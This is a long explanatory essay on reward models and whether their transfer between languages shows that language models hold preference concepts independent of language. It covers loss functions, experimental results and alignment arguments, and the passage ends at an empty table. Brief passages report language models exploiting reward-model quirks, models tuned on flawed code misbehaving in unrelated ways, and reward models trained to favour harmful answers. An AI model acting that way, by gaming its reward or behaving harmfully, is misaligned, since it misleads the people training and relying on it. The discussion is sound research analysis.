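# Does the Transfer of Reward Models Between Languages Show That Language Models Represent Human Preferences Independently of Language?

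## How a reward model learns from preferences, and what transfer between languages means

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number instead of a next word. The number rates the quality of a piece of text, usually an answer to a request. Developers train the model on records of which answers people preferred, then use its scores to train or steer another language model. Most of those records are in English, but a reward model trained only on English records often ranks answers correctly in Spanish or Korean too. One explanation is that the underlying language model already contained a concept of what people prefer that doesn't depend on any particular language. Other explanations don't require such a concept, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how reward models are made.

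### The starting model

Every reward model begins as an ordinary language model. In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts each next token better. The text may be in many languages. According to *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024), multilingual text made up 8% of the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, or 1.2 trillion tokens. For Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family, the paper gives a total of more than 7 trillion tokens in over 30 languages. Nothing in the training objective requires the network to handle a sentence and its translation alike, so if it does, that is a by-product of predicting text well.

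The network turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer revises it using information from other tokens (in most current models, only earlier ones). The vector at a given layer is called the hidden state. At the last layer, the final token's hidden state must contain all the information the network will use to predict the next token. The word-predicting output stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary and scores each token by taking the dot product of its vector with this hidden state.

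Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. Developers usually add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and often train it on preferences too. "Starting model" can mean the result of any of these stages. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) built their reward models on models that had been through supervised fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which are finished chat models. If a reward model built on a finished chat model does well in Korean, its performance may come partly from the chat model's earlier tuning, which the reward model's own labels don't record.

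### From labelled pairs to a score

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual construction. The developer copies the starting model, takes off the word-predicting output and puts a linear layer with one output in its place. If $h(x,y)$ is the last hidden state after a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the score is

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b,$$

where $w$ is a vector as long as the hidden state and $b$ is a constant. The old output had a vector for every token in the vocabulary. The new one has only $w$, so the score measures how far the hidden state reaches along one direction. Hong and colleagues fill $w$ with random numbers at the start, which means that before training the score is noise.

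A reward model learns from preference labels. Usually a person sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks the better one, which gives a preferred response $y_w$ (the winner) and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (the loser). The labels can also come from a model. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, labeled 60,000 of the roughly 108,000 pairs from which Hong and colleagues drew their training set.

To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It ties the probability that people prefer one response to the difference between the two scores:

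$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the weights so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all labelled pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the preferred response in a pair scores 2 and the other scores 1, the difference is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1, $\sigma(-1)$ is about 0.27, and the loss is about 1.31. The slope of the loss has magnitude 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a pair in the wrong order changes the weights more than a pair in the right order. A pair already ten points apart in the right order changes them very little.

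This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.31 as 2 and 1. A reward model could therefore subtract three points from the score of every Spanish response and still order each Spanish pair correctly.

Wu and colleagues print the pairwise objective correctly, as a quantity to maximise and so without the minus sign. Lambert and colleagues' $\log(1 + e^{r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w)})$ is the same loss in other notation. Hong and colleagues' version lacks both the logarithm and the minus sign. Taken literally, it would be 0.73 for the pair in the right order and 0.27 for the pair in the wrong order, so minimising it would train the model to score the worse response higher. Their reward models rank responses far better than chance, so the error is almost certainly in the printed formula and not in the code.

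Some labels concern one response at a time. In the summarisation data of Wu and colleagues, people labelled each summary good or bad, so the reward model is a plain classifier. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(r)$ for a good summary and $-\log(1-\sigma(r))$ for a bad one. Their printed formula mistakenly has $1-r$ in place of $r$ in the second term. These labels do fix the level of the scores, at least in the language of the labels, because $\sigma(r)$ is now the probability that the summary is good.

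In either case, one number has to represent everything people like or dislike about an answer. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a set of teaching slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback, real preferences drift over time, depend on framing and have many dimensions, which the method reduces to a single score. At most, this score carries over to Korean.

Training normally fits $w$ and also adjusts either the whole network or an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers add to the network's layers. If training fitted only $w$, the reward model would rely on what the starting model already represented, and good rankings in Korean would be fairly direct evidence about the starting model. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, measured how much adjusting the network matters on gemma-2B-it,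 a small chat model from Google. They first froze the network and trained only a new nonlinear output, which is somewhat more flexible than $w$. After training on 400,000 labelled pairs, it picked the preferred response in 63.8% of the held-out pairs, compared with 72.1% when the whole network was trainable. With only 40,000 pairs, the results were 63.9% and 68.8%, so ten times the data did not improve the frozen network's accuracy but raised the trainable network's by 3.3 points.

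Guessing gives 50%, so the fixed features alone took the frozen version more than half of the way from guessing to the fully trained result. The rest of the improvement depended on changing the features. One small model is limited evidence, and a better way of reading the frozen states might have narrowed the gap, but training a reward model in the usual way clearly does more than read out what the starting model already represents.

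Changing the network can also distort useful features early in training, because the new output is randomly initialised. Yang and colleagues kept the word-predicting output beside the new one and trained both, so that the hidden states stayed useful for generating text. Accuracy rose from 73.4% to 79.8% on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers that differed from the training data.

### What the score is for

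The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates $n$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the response with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly one named PPO, for proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left to itself this process tends to end in text that scores well and that people do not like, because the reward model is only an approximation of their judgment. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, the algorithm maximises the average of

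$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the model after supervised fine-tuning. They set $\beta$ to 0.1. A response that has become a hundred times as probable as it used to be then loses $0.1 \times \log 100$, or about 0.46 points of reward.

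Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. A reward model that gets the order right in a new language but stretches or shrinks the gaps would therefore work better for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning.

### Carrying a reward model into another language

Both uses need a reward model that works in the language of the responses, but most languages have few preference labels. Plain text is easy to collect, whereas labels require people to compare answers. Wu and colleagues proposed reward transfer, which avoids collecting labels in the language of the responses. They train a reward model on labels in one language, the source language, and apply it unchanged to responses in another, the target language. For example, an English reward model might score several Spanish summaries of a Spanish article and pick one.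 The network was pretrained on plenty of Spanish text, but it was not trained on preference labels for Spanish summaries.

They expect this to work because a good answer usually remains good in translation, so a model that can judge answers in one language should be able to judge them in another, provided that it understands both. They consider it a mild assumption that a good answer stays good when translated, though they grant that it can fail where the task depends on culture. The practice is now common enough that other methods build on it. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) uses an English-trained reward model to rank responses within each of many languages and finds the rankings useful in most of them. However, *Relic* (2025) reports unreliable scores in Indic languages for which little text exists.

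The main alternative is translate-train, in which the developer machine-translates the labelled pairs into the target language, keeps the original labels, and trains a new reward model on the result. This also assumes that each judgment still holds after translation. It requires a separate reward model for each target language, and every translation error goes into the training data. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea without a separate reward model. It uses gpt-5-chat to translate 3,000 English preference pairs into each target language and trains language models directly on the translated pairs.

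Hong and colleagues compare English reward models with "target language" ones, which were trained on machine translations of the same English pairs (translate-train). They are therefore comparing original labels with translated ones, rather than English speakers' judgments with Korean speakers'. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, had human ratings made separately in each language.

Researchers usually measure transfer by pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. RewardBench, the English test set of Lambert and colleagues, applies this measure to 2,985 prompts: 358 for ordinary chat, 456 for chat with trick questions and subtle differences, 740 for safety and 1,431 for reasoning. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, which the reward model scores separately.

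Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench*, a multilingual version of RewardBench, by translating the original into 23 languages with Google Translate, having people check the output, and dropping prompts with several errors or with concepts specific to English. They also added a task of choosing the better of two translations, which brings the total to 66,787 instances. Hong and colleagues made a separate "Multilingual RewardBench" by translating RewardBench into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, so figures from the two are not directly comparable.

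High accuracy on these translated sets should be interpreted with some care. In 984 of the 2,985 original prompts, the choice is between working and faulty code, which looks much the same in a Korean conversation as in an English one. The labels also come from the English original, so a reward model that scores well in Korean matches judgments made about the English text, which Korean speakers may or may not share. The original benchmark is rather easy by now, too. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) mostly offer four responses of which only one is right, so guessing yields 25%. They find that reward models score about 20 points lower there than on the first RewardBench.

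Suppose a reward model trained only on English labels still ranks the better of two Korean answers first much more often than not. The starting model may already have contained, before any labelling, a representation of what people would judge to be good that is the same for Korean and English. Or training on the English labels may have built that judgment from more ordinary features that the two languages share, perhaps only the length and layout of an answer.

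## The argument from transfer to preference concepts, and its rivals

The inference from reward transfer to preference concepts has four premises.

1. A reward model trained on labels in one language orders responses correctly in other languages.
2. It does so because its score depends on features that the languages share inside the model.
3. Those features represent what people prefer, and are not cues that merely correlate with the labels.
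4. The features were in the starting model before preference training.

If all four premises hold, pretrained language models contain language-agnostic preference concepts. Researchers can test premise 1 by measurement, and they state it with some confidence. Hong and colleagues call English preference data a *lingua franca* for reward modelling, and Wu and colleagues report consistent benefits from transfer in both summarisation and open-ended dialogue. Premise 1 is enough for anyone who only wants to rank Korean answers. The dispute is over whether good Korean rankings support a claim about what the model learned in pretraining.

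### What would count as a preference concept

A preference concept is an internal feature that represents how good people would judge a response to be. A feature here is a number computed from the hidden state, such as how far the state lies along some direction. "Represents" needs more explanation because researchers use it in several senses.

In the weakest sense, a feature represents whatever it carries information about. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, places this sense at its lowest level. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and every hidden layer represents the network's input. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. But a hidden state carries information about nearly everything in the input text, so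 a successful probe for "people would like this" is weak evidence about what the model does with that information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the same point about mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence. A system's states can depend heavily on something in the world without any of them playing the role of representing it.

A stronger sense of representation also requires the system to use the information to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses this criterion, which Harding proposed in 2023. Researchers can check it by changing the feature and watching the output. A model can easily pass the information test and fail this one. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tested networks against criteria based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of concepts. The networks met several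 of the criteria but failed the ones about causality.

A model's use of a feature also isn't enough to make that feature a preference concept. For example, a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores uses a length feature, which isn't a preference concept. A preference concept must therefore be a feature that varies with how good people would judge a response to be, even when their judgment doesn't track length, topic or tone, and that changes the model's output accordingly when someone changes the feature.

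Sentiment is probably the easiest correlate to mistake for quality, since people tend to like answers that sound warm. The two differ when someone asks for a scathing film review, because the best response is hostile. Topic is even easier to distinguish from quality, since two answers can both be about a painkiller while one gives the right dose and the other ten times as much.

A preference concept can also misrepresent a particular response. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the possibility of misrepresentation as a condition for representing something, alongside information and use. *Representation in large language models* argues against including it. Errors are useful evidence either way. Suppose an answer gives the wrong year for a battle, but the feature is still high. The starting model may have learned the wrong year in pretraining, or the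 feature may only track the answer's confident tone. Adding a reliable source with the right year to the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. The feature should then drop if it is a preference concept, but stay about the same if it only tracks tone.

According to Premise 4, the preference concept exists in a model that doesn't rank anything, so it must have had some other use there. It plausibly helped the model predict what comes next in a forum thread, where a good answer makes "thanks, that worked" more likely and a bad answer makes a correction more likely. Pretraining on enough such threads would favor a feature that tracks how people receive an answer.

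### Three strengths of "language-agnostic"

Let $T$ stand for translation. The weakest property that deserves the name is order invariance, which means that translating a pair never changes which response scores higher:

$$r(x,y_1) > r(x,y_2) \iff r(Tx,Ty_1) > r(Tx,Ty_2).$$

Score invariance is stronger. It requires $r(Tx,Ty) = r(x,y)$, so each response keeps its score.

High pairwise accuracy in two languages doesn't establish even order invariance. Suppose a reward model correctly ranks 70% of English pairs and 70% of their Korean translations. The two orders always agree if its mistakes fall on the same pairs in both languages, but they agree on only 40% of pairs if the mistakes never overlap.

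Both properties concern outputs, but the argument's conclusion requires a single feature inside the model that, when changed, moves the scores the same way in every language. Researchers can test for such a feature with activation patching, by copying the relevant part of the hidden state from a high-scoring English response into a low-scoring Korean one and checking whether the Korean score rises. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets a similar standard for beliefs, called uniformity, under which the same representation should serve across domains. It treats uniformity as a matter of degree and expects real models to fall between the extremes, which seems a sensible expectation for languages too.

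Two separate mechanisms, one for each language, could produce identical scores. But when all the labels are English, preference training has no material from which to build a separate Korean mechanism, so transfer is decent evidence for a shared one. A shared mechanism still doesn't guarantee identical scores, because the language of a text may itself affect the score.

Preferences may differ between language groups, which complicates the question of whose preferences the concept stands for. Suppose English-speaking raters prefer a blunt correction and Korean raters prefer a softened one. If a feature followed each group's judgment, translation would reverse its order for some pairs, which would violate order invariance. A feature that kept the English order would be order-invariant, but it would stand for what English-speaking raters prefer, even when it scored Korean text for Korean readers.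 On pairs like these, perfect order invariance counts against the idea that the model represents what people in general prefer.

### An arbitrary rule that transfers

Suppose a starting model computes three features for every response, each either 1 or 0, and computes the same values for a text and its translation. Feature $a$ is 1 if the response mentions an animal, $c$ is 1 if it is correct, and $p$ is 1 if it is polite. Someone labels 400 pairs of English responses by the rule "prefer the response that mentions an animal". Exactly one response in each pair mentions an animal. That response is the only correct one in 100 pairs, the only incorrect one in another 100, the only polite one in another 100, and the only impolite one in the last 100. The two responses in each pair match in every other respect. The labeller mislabels five pairs in each group of 100.

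The reward model is a weighted sum, $r = w_a a + w_c c + w_p p$, and training minimises the usual pairwise loss. The minimum lies where the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the labels, so for the four groups of pairs

$$\sigma(w_a + w_c) = \sigma(w_a - w_c) = \sigma(w_a + w_p) = \sigma(w_a - w_p) = 0.95.$$

This forces $w_c = w_p = 0$ and leaves $w_a = \ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$.

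Now suppose someone asks in Korean how to treat a burn. A correct, polite answer that mentions no animal scores 0, while a wrong, rude answer that mentions a cat scores 2.94. The reward model ranks the wrong answer higher and predicts that the labeller would agree 95% of the time. The rule has transferred perfectly, because the model will favour the response that mentions an animal in every Korean pair where only one does, although it was trained on no Korean labels.

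The starting model had a feature for animals, as any decent model of text would, and the labels gave that feature a weight. This is no reason to infer that the starting model preferred animals. The transfer does show that the two languages share the feature, because the Korean ranking would have been no better than chance if the model had represented animals in Korean text along an unrelated direction. Transfer therefore supports premise 2, that the reward model uses shared features, but not premise 3, that those features represent what people prefer.

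Little changes if we replace the arbitrary rule with real preferences. If, other things equal, people pick the correct response 88% of the time and the polite one 73% of the time, and animals make no difference to their choice, then the fitted weights are about 2 for $c$, 1 for $p$ and 0 for $a$. If Korean readers share these preferences, the score $2c + p$ ranks Korean answers as they would. But no feature of the starting model represented how good an answer is, and that quantity first appeared when training fitted the weights.

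The starting model might instead have had a fourth feature, $g$, that already equalled $2c + p$. Training could then have put a weight of 1 on $g$ and 0 on the other three. The two reward models would give identical scores to every response in every language, so no amount of ranking data could distinguish them.

Alternatively, the reward model may have learned to score answers mostly by length, because the correct answer in the labelled pairs was nearly always the longer one. Such a model would also transfer, since translation roughly preserves relative length. Ranking data can reveal this if it includes pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

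### What each account predicts

The feature $g$ illustrates the pre-existing concept account, on which the preference concept was in the model before preference training and the labels only selected it. The sum $2c + p$ illustrates the learned weighting account, on which the reward model learns from the labels how to weigh many ordinary features that languages share. Length illustrates the surface cue account, on which the reward follows cues that correlate with the labels and survive translation. A real reward model probably involves a mix of these, but the accounts predict different results on four kinds of test.

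| Account | Number of labels needed | Arbitrary labels | Untuned starting model | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-existing concept | Few | Harder to learn than real preferences, if the rule is as complex | Contains a single feature that ranks responses well in every language | Score stays put while people's judgment does |
| Learned weighting | More, growing with the number of features that matter | As easy as real preferences of the same complexity | Contains the ingredients, but no ready-made ranking | Score moves if an ingredient moves |
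| Surface cue | Few, if one cue dominates | Easy if a cue marks the preferred response | Contains the cue | Score moves with length, format or style, even at equal quality |

Rewording is the best test of the surface cue account. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called confound-then-deconfound. In the examples, a user always picks an option that combines one value with one superficial trait, such as avoiding harm in formal language, over an option that combines a different value with the opposite trait, such as justice in informal language. The test question swaps the traits, so the model must choose between formal justice and informal harm avoidance. Nine models chose the option with the user's preferred value only 30% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%.

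Ashkinaze and colleagues tested language models, not reward models, by giving them up to 40 examples in a prompt and asking which option the user would pick next. The examples fit a rule based on a value and a rule based on formal language equally well, so a model that followed the formal language made no logical mistake. The result still suggests that models don't automatically favor a value over a superficial trait when the data allow either. The design could easily be adapted to reward transfer by having the value and the trait coincide in the English labels, then separating them in Korean pairs. A reward model that followed the value in Korean would be evidence against the surface cue account, but it could still be using either a weighted sum or a ready-made concept.

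Arbitrary labels can separate those two, but only if the rule that assigns them is about as complex as real preferences. "Mentions an animal" is too simple. A fairer rule would combine as many ordinary features as real preferences do, with weights drawn at random. If training needed far more labels for that rule than for real preferences, something in the starting model must have favoured the real ones. Reversed preferences are a poor control because a ready-made concept would make them easy to learn too, since training would only have to give $g$ a negative weight. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models trained on 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful responses also favoured harm in answers to unrelated general questions, while a benign control showed no such spread. A negative weight on a ready-made concept of good answers would produce that result, but so would a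 positive weight on an ordinary feature for harm.

Tests on untuned models are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Researchers may miss a good ranking because they read the model badly, or find one that rests on fluency or another correlate of preference. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports 51% to 60% accuracy for an untuned base model on Korean, Thai and Chinese pairs, against 57% to 68% after English preference training, results that fit either account. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces biases in reward models to the pretrained models they were built from, which is evidence that models acquire something value-laden before they are trained on preference labels. But the biases differ between the Llama and Gemma families, so what a reward model inherits can't simply be what people prefer.

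### Can so few labels teach something so complex?

The best reply to the animal example is that the rule is trivial, whereas human preferences are intricate. Learning to spot animals takes only a handful of labels and shows nothing. But if a reward model learns what people like in an answer from a modest number of labels, and then applies it in Korean, most of that intricacy must already have been in the starting model.

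*Complexity of value* states the premise behind this reply, which is that what people would want an AI to want is complicated in the Kolmogorov sense, meaning that even the shortest program that specifies it is long. A label that picks one of two responses carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand labels carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about one sentence of plain text. If no single sentence could define what people like in an answer from scratch, then a reward model that learned it from a thousand labels got most of the definition elsewhere.

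Developers often use far more labels than that. Yang and colleagues' smaller training set had 40,000 pairs, whose labels carry up to 5,000 bytes of information, or roughly two pages of text. That is enough for a serviceable rating guide, but such a guide only works for raters who already understand "correct" and "rude", which is a problem for the reply. The counting argument shows that the starting model contributed a great deal. It could have contributed a finished judgment of quality, or only concepts such as correctness and rudeness, which the labels then taught it to combine into a judgment.

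The number of training labels can still help distinguish these accounts, if it is small enough. Suppose the finished concept is one of 4,096 candidate features, so that picking it out takes 12 bits. If the right feature agrees with the labels 70% of the time and the others agree half the time, each label provides only about 0.12 bits, so training would need at least about 100 labels. A weighted sum of several hundred features would normally take many more, since training has to find a weight for each. If a reward model reached its full accuracy after a few hundred labels, that would therefore be hard to explain by learned weighting, unless a handful of features accounted for nearly all of its accuracy. Surface cues could still explain it, because length is also a single feature. A test with few labels therefore needs to use pairs in which the obvious cues favor the response people rejected.

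It also needs the right starting model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) added a stage of preference training between pretraining and training on the final labels, and found that the reward model then needed far fewer of those labels. A finished chat model may also need fewer labels because of its earlier tuning.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, by Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, links efficient learning of human values to having representations that resemble people's. That fits the reply, but it fits the learned weighting account equally well, since someone who sorts the world into roughly the same categories as other people will pick up their tastes quickly without having had them beforehand.

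### The claim that values are natural abstractions

A theoretical argument for the pre-existing concept account predates the experiments on reward transfer. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they do, so in one sense it contains their values, but nobody could point to the values in it. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. But neural networks trained to predict often represent "tree" simply, as one neuron or one direction. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The position of each molecule in the bark makes no difference at a distance, so a network that can't track everything does well to drop it and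 keep the summary.

He thought human values were probably similar, and gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of them. A learner with access to such a system could then score well just by using the embedded values, even if the labels were noisy. This adds a mechanism to premise 4. If values are a property of the world that any good predictor summarises, there is no obvious reason for the summary to depend on language.

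Wentworth was much less confident about the second half. Any set of labels is a proxy for what people want, and a learner with good enough data may model the process that produced the labels instead of the values behind them. The data have to be good enough for the learner to identify human values, but not so good that it also learns the quirks of the labelling, and he allowed that meeting both conditions may be impossible. Even assuming the simple embedding, he put the chance of getting an aligned system this way at 10% to 20%. For a reward model, the quirks of the labelling include raters' preference for long answers, so the main rival to his hopeful scenario closely resembles the surface cue account.

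In later discussion Wentworth narrowed the claim about values. He put the probability that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but he was less sure about the values themselves, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. The narrower claim fits learned weighting better than a ready-made concept. If correctness, kindness and freedom are natural abstractions but the trade-offs between them are not, then languages will share those concepts, and a reward model will have to learn the weights from the labels.

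Others have defended something closer to the original version. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, objected to an essay that he thought confused an AI's ability to work out what people want, which he considered obvious, with its caring about what they want. Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the essay, replied that Soares had missed its argument that human values are easy for a network both to learn and to connect to its decisions. Joe Carlsmith takes a milder position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He thinks pretraining on human text plausibly gives a model concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early on, and that this makes those concepts more likely to shape its motivations, though a model could have them without being motivated by them.

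Soares's distinction matters less for reward models than for AI agents, because preference training connects the score to something whether or not the model cares about anything. It is still an open question what that something is. Carlsmith's examples don't answer it, because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict (a clear answer to a question about poisons may be both helpful and harmful), and having a separate concept for each doesn't determine how to weigh one against the other.

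Sceptics doubt that the connection would be to the right thing. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to write flawed code, and the models began to misbehave in unrelated ways. The page describes this as mildly good news, since good behaviours seem to be correlated too, but questions whether the "goodness" direction inside the model is really goodness. The direction might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. It might then correlate closely with what people prefer, but fail the definition used here in the cases where the two diverge. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that training's bias towards simplicity helps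 competence carry over to new situations much more than it helps models act in line with human values.

A similar debate took place over instruction-following. OpenAI fine-tuned its InstructGPT models with human feedback on mostly English prompts and found that they followed instructions in other languages too. Jan Leike, who worked on the models, wrote on Twitter that the team still didn't know why and wished someone would find out. One response on the forum LessWrong was that this needed little explanation, because "following instructions" is a natural abstraction and a model that can already read Chinese has no other natural way to extend what it learned in English. Others answered that a result can be unsurprising and still lack an explanation. A more mechanical proposal was that feedback mostly changes parts of the network that don't depend on language, while other parts handle translation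 to and from each language.

That proposal amounts only to premise 2, and it would explain the animal rule just as well. The appeal to natural abstractions is closer to the full argument, but it assumes that there is only one natural way to extend the English training to other languages. That assumption is fairly convincing for instructions, but preferences have several natural extensions, since "prefer the better answer", "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer what English-speaking raters would like" all apply easily to Korean.

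## How well reward models work in languages without preference labels

The main evidence for Premise 1, that a reward model trained on labels in one language ranks responses correctly in others, comes from experiments by Wu and colleagues. Their design has fewer confounds than those of most later studies, because readers of each language provided the labels and no earlier round of preference training could have produced the transfer.

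### Labels collected in each language

For summarisation, Wu and colleagues used Seahorse, a dataset of rated summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Raters judged each summary on six points, and Wu and colleagues trained the reward models only on the last, which covers the other five. English had about 14,000 training ratings and the other languages about 8,000 each. These reward models started from mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters. For dialogue, they used OpenAssistant chat transcripts in which people had compared replies, with 22,076 pairs in English, 13,714 in Spanish and 2,627 in Russian. The dialogue reward models started from PaLM-2-XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2.

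Each summary reward model classified held-out summaries in all six languages as good or bad. On average, it was right 70.2% of the time in the language it was trained on and 66.7% of the time in the other five. Always giving the more common rating would have been right 59.1% of the time, so about two thirds of the improvement over that baseline carried over to other languages. Models beat the baseline in 27 of the 30 pairings of a model with a language it wasn't trained on. The other three pairings all involved Vietnamese, where the baseline was 67.9% because that share of the summaries had the same rating. These figures may understate how well the models' ranking of summaries carries over, because classification also needs the scores to be at the right level.

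The dialogue labels compare two replies, so accuracy on them measures how often a reward model ranks the two correctly. The English reward model ordered 68.4% of Spanish pairs correctly, slightly more than the Spanish one (67.8%). On Russian pairs it reached 76.3%, against 64.4% for the Russian reward model, which was trained on about an eighth as many labels. The Russian test set had only 135 pairs, so the exact size of this gap is unreliable. The Russian reward model transferred poorly, ordering 56.6% of English pairs correctly. A rule based only on length scored between 66% and 71% in the three languages, so the dialogue results alone don't rule out that the reward models relied on a surface cue.

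Wu and colleagues focused more on whether the rankings were useful, which they tested mainly with best-of-n sampling. A summarization model wrote 64 summaries of each document in the target language, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. A judge then compared that pick with what the summarization model produced without a reward model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the pick, so a reward model that scored at random would get about 50%. The table gives the win rates when the judge was PaLM-2-L, a much larger version of PaLM 2.

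| Language of the labels | German summaries | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| English | 56.4 | 55.5 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| Spanish | 51.9 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| Turkish | 53.3 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| Vietnamese | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 58.0 |

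The 30 foreign pairings average 58.8% and the six native ones 58.7%, so using labels from another language did not lower the average. Four pairings fell below 50%, all of them Russian or Vietnamese reward models applied to German or English. In 17 of the 30 foreign pairings, the foreign reward model beat the native one. This is probably partly because some languages yielded better reward models. The English reward model, which had the most labels, beat the native one in all five other languages, while the Russian reward model did worse than all five foreign ones on Russian summaries. Wu and colleagues also suspect that a language model more easily exploits the quirks of a reward model trained in its own language. Neither explanation requires that the labels selected a universal concept of a good summary.

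Human judges who reported being native or advanced speakers checked the English and Spanish results. When the reward models were used for reinforcement learning instead of best-of-64, all ten foreign pairings won between 58.7% and 66.2% of their 250 comparisons. The Vietnamese reward model had the highest win rate, on English summaries, where the English reward model won 61.4%. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the human judgments support the claim that foreign reward models help but not the claim that they beat native ones. Dialogue results, based on 100 comparisons each, were more mixed. Picks by the Spanish reward model won 71.4% of the English comparisons, but picks by the English one won only 52.0% of the Spanish comparisons. PaLM-2-L, the automatic judge, agreed with people on 65% of English and 66% of Spanish summary comparisons, about as often as two people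 agree with each other.

Translating the labels and training a new reward model on them did slightly worse than plain transfer, with an average win rate of 57.5% over the same 30 pairings. Most of the difference came from the five pairings whose labels were originally English, where transfer had a win rate of 64.7% and translation 58.7%. Over the other 25 pairings the two were nearly level, at 57.6% and about 57.3%. Wu and colleagues also pooled the German and English labels, hoping that a bilingual reward model would depend less on language, but it did no better than the English one alone.

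The best pairings of languages were hard to predict. Language family did not help, since under reinforcement learning English gained most from Vietnamese, an unrelated language. A language's ranking as a source also did not match its amount of pretraining text or its number of labels. Wu and colleagues tested 123 features from WALS, an atlas of the sounds and grammar of the world's languages, by comparing pairings that share a feature with pairings that don't. No feature made a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, four passed the 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly six expected by chance.

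Even accuracy on the labelled data barely predicted win rate. The rankings of source languages by these two measures had a Kendall correlation of about 0.1, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Win rate also depended on how developers used the reward model. The Vietnamese reward model made German summaries worse with best-of-64 (a 46.5% win rate) but much better with reinforcement learning (63.9%).

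If transfer depended on shared vocabulary or word order, reward models should have transferred better between related languages than between unrelated ones. They did not, which is mild evidence that transfer depends on more abstract features. The evidence is mild because a sample of six languages can reveal only a very strong pattern, and all six have plenty of text.

### English labels against their translations

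Hong and colleagues studied general chat, safety and reasoning instead of summaries. They trained one reward model on 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets and another on each of four machine translations of those pairs. They tested the models on translations of RewardBench. Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy of the model trained on the English pairs, followed by the accuracy of the model trained on pairs translated into the test language.

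| Test language | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
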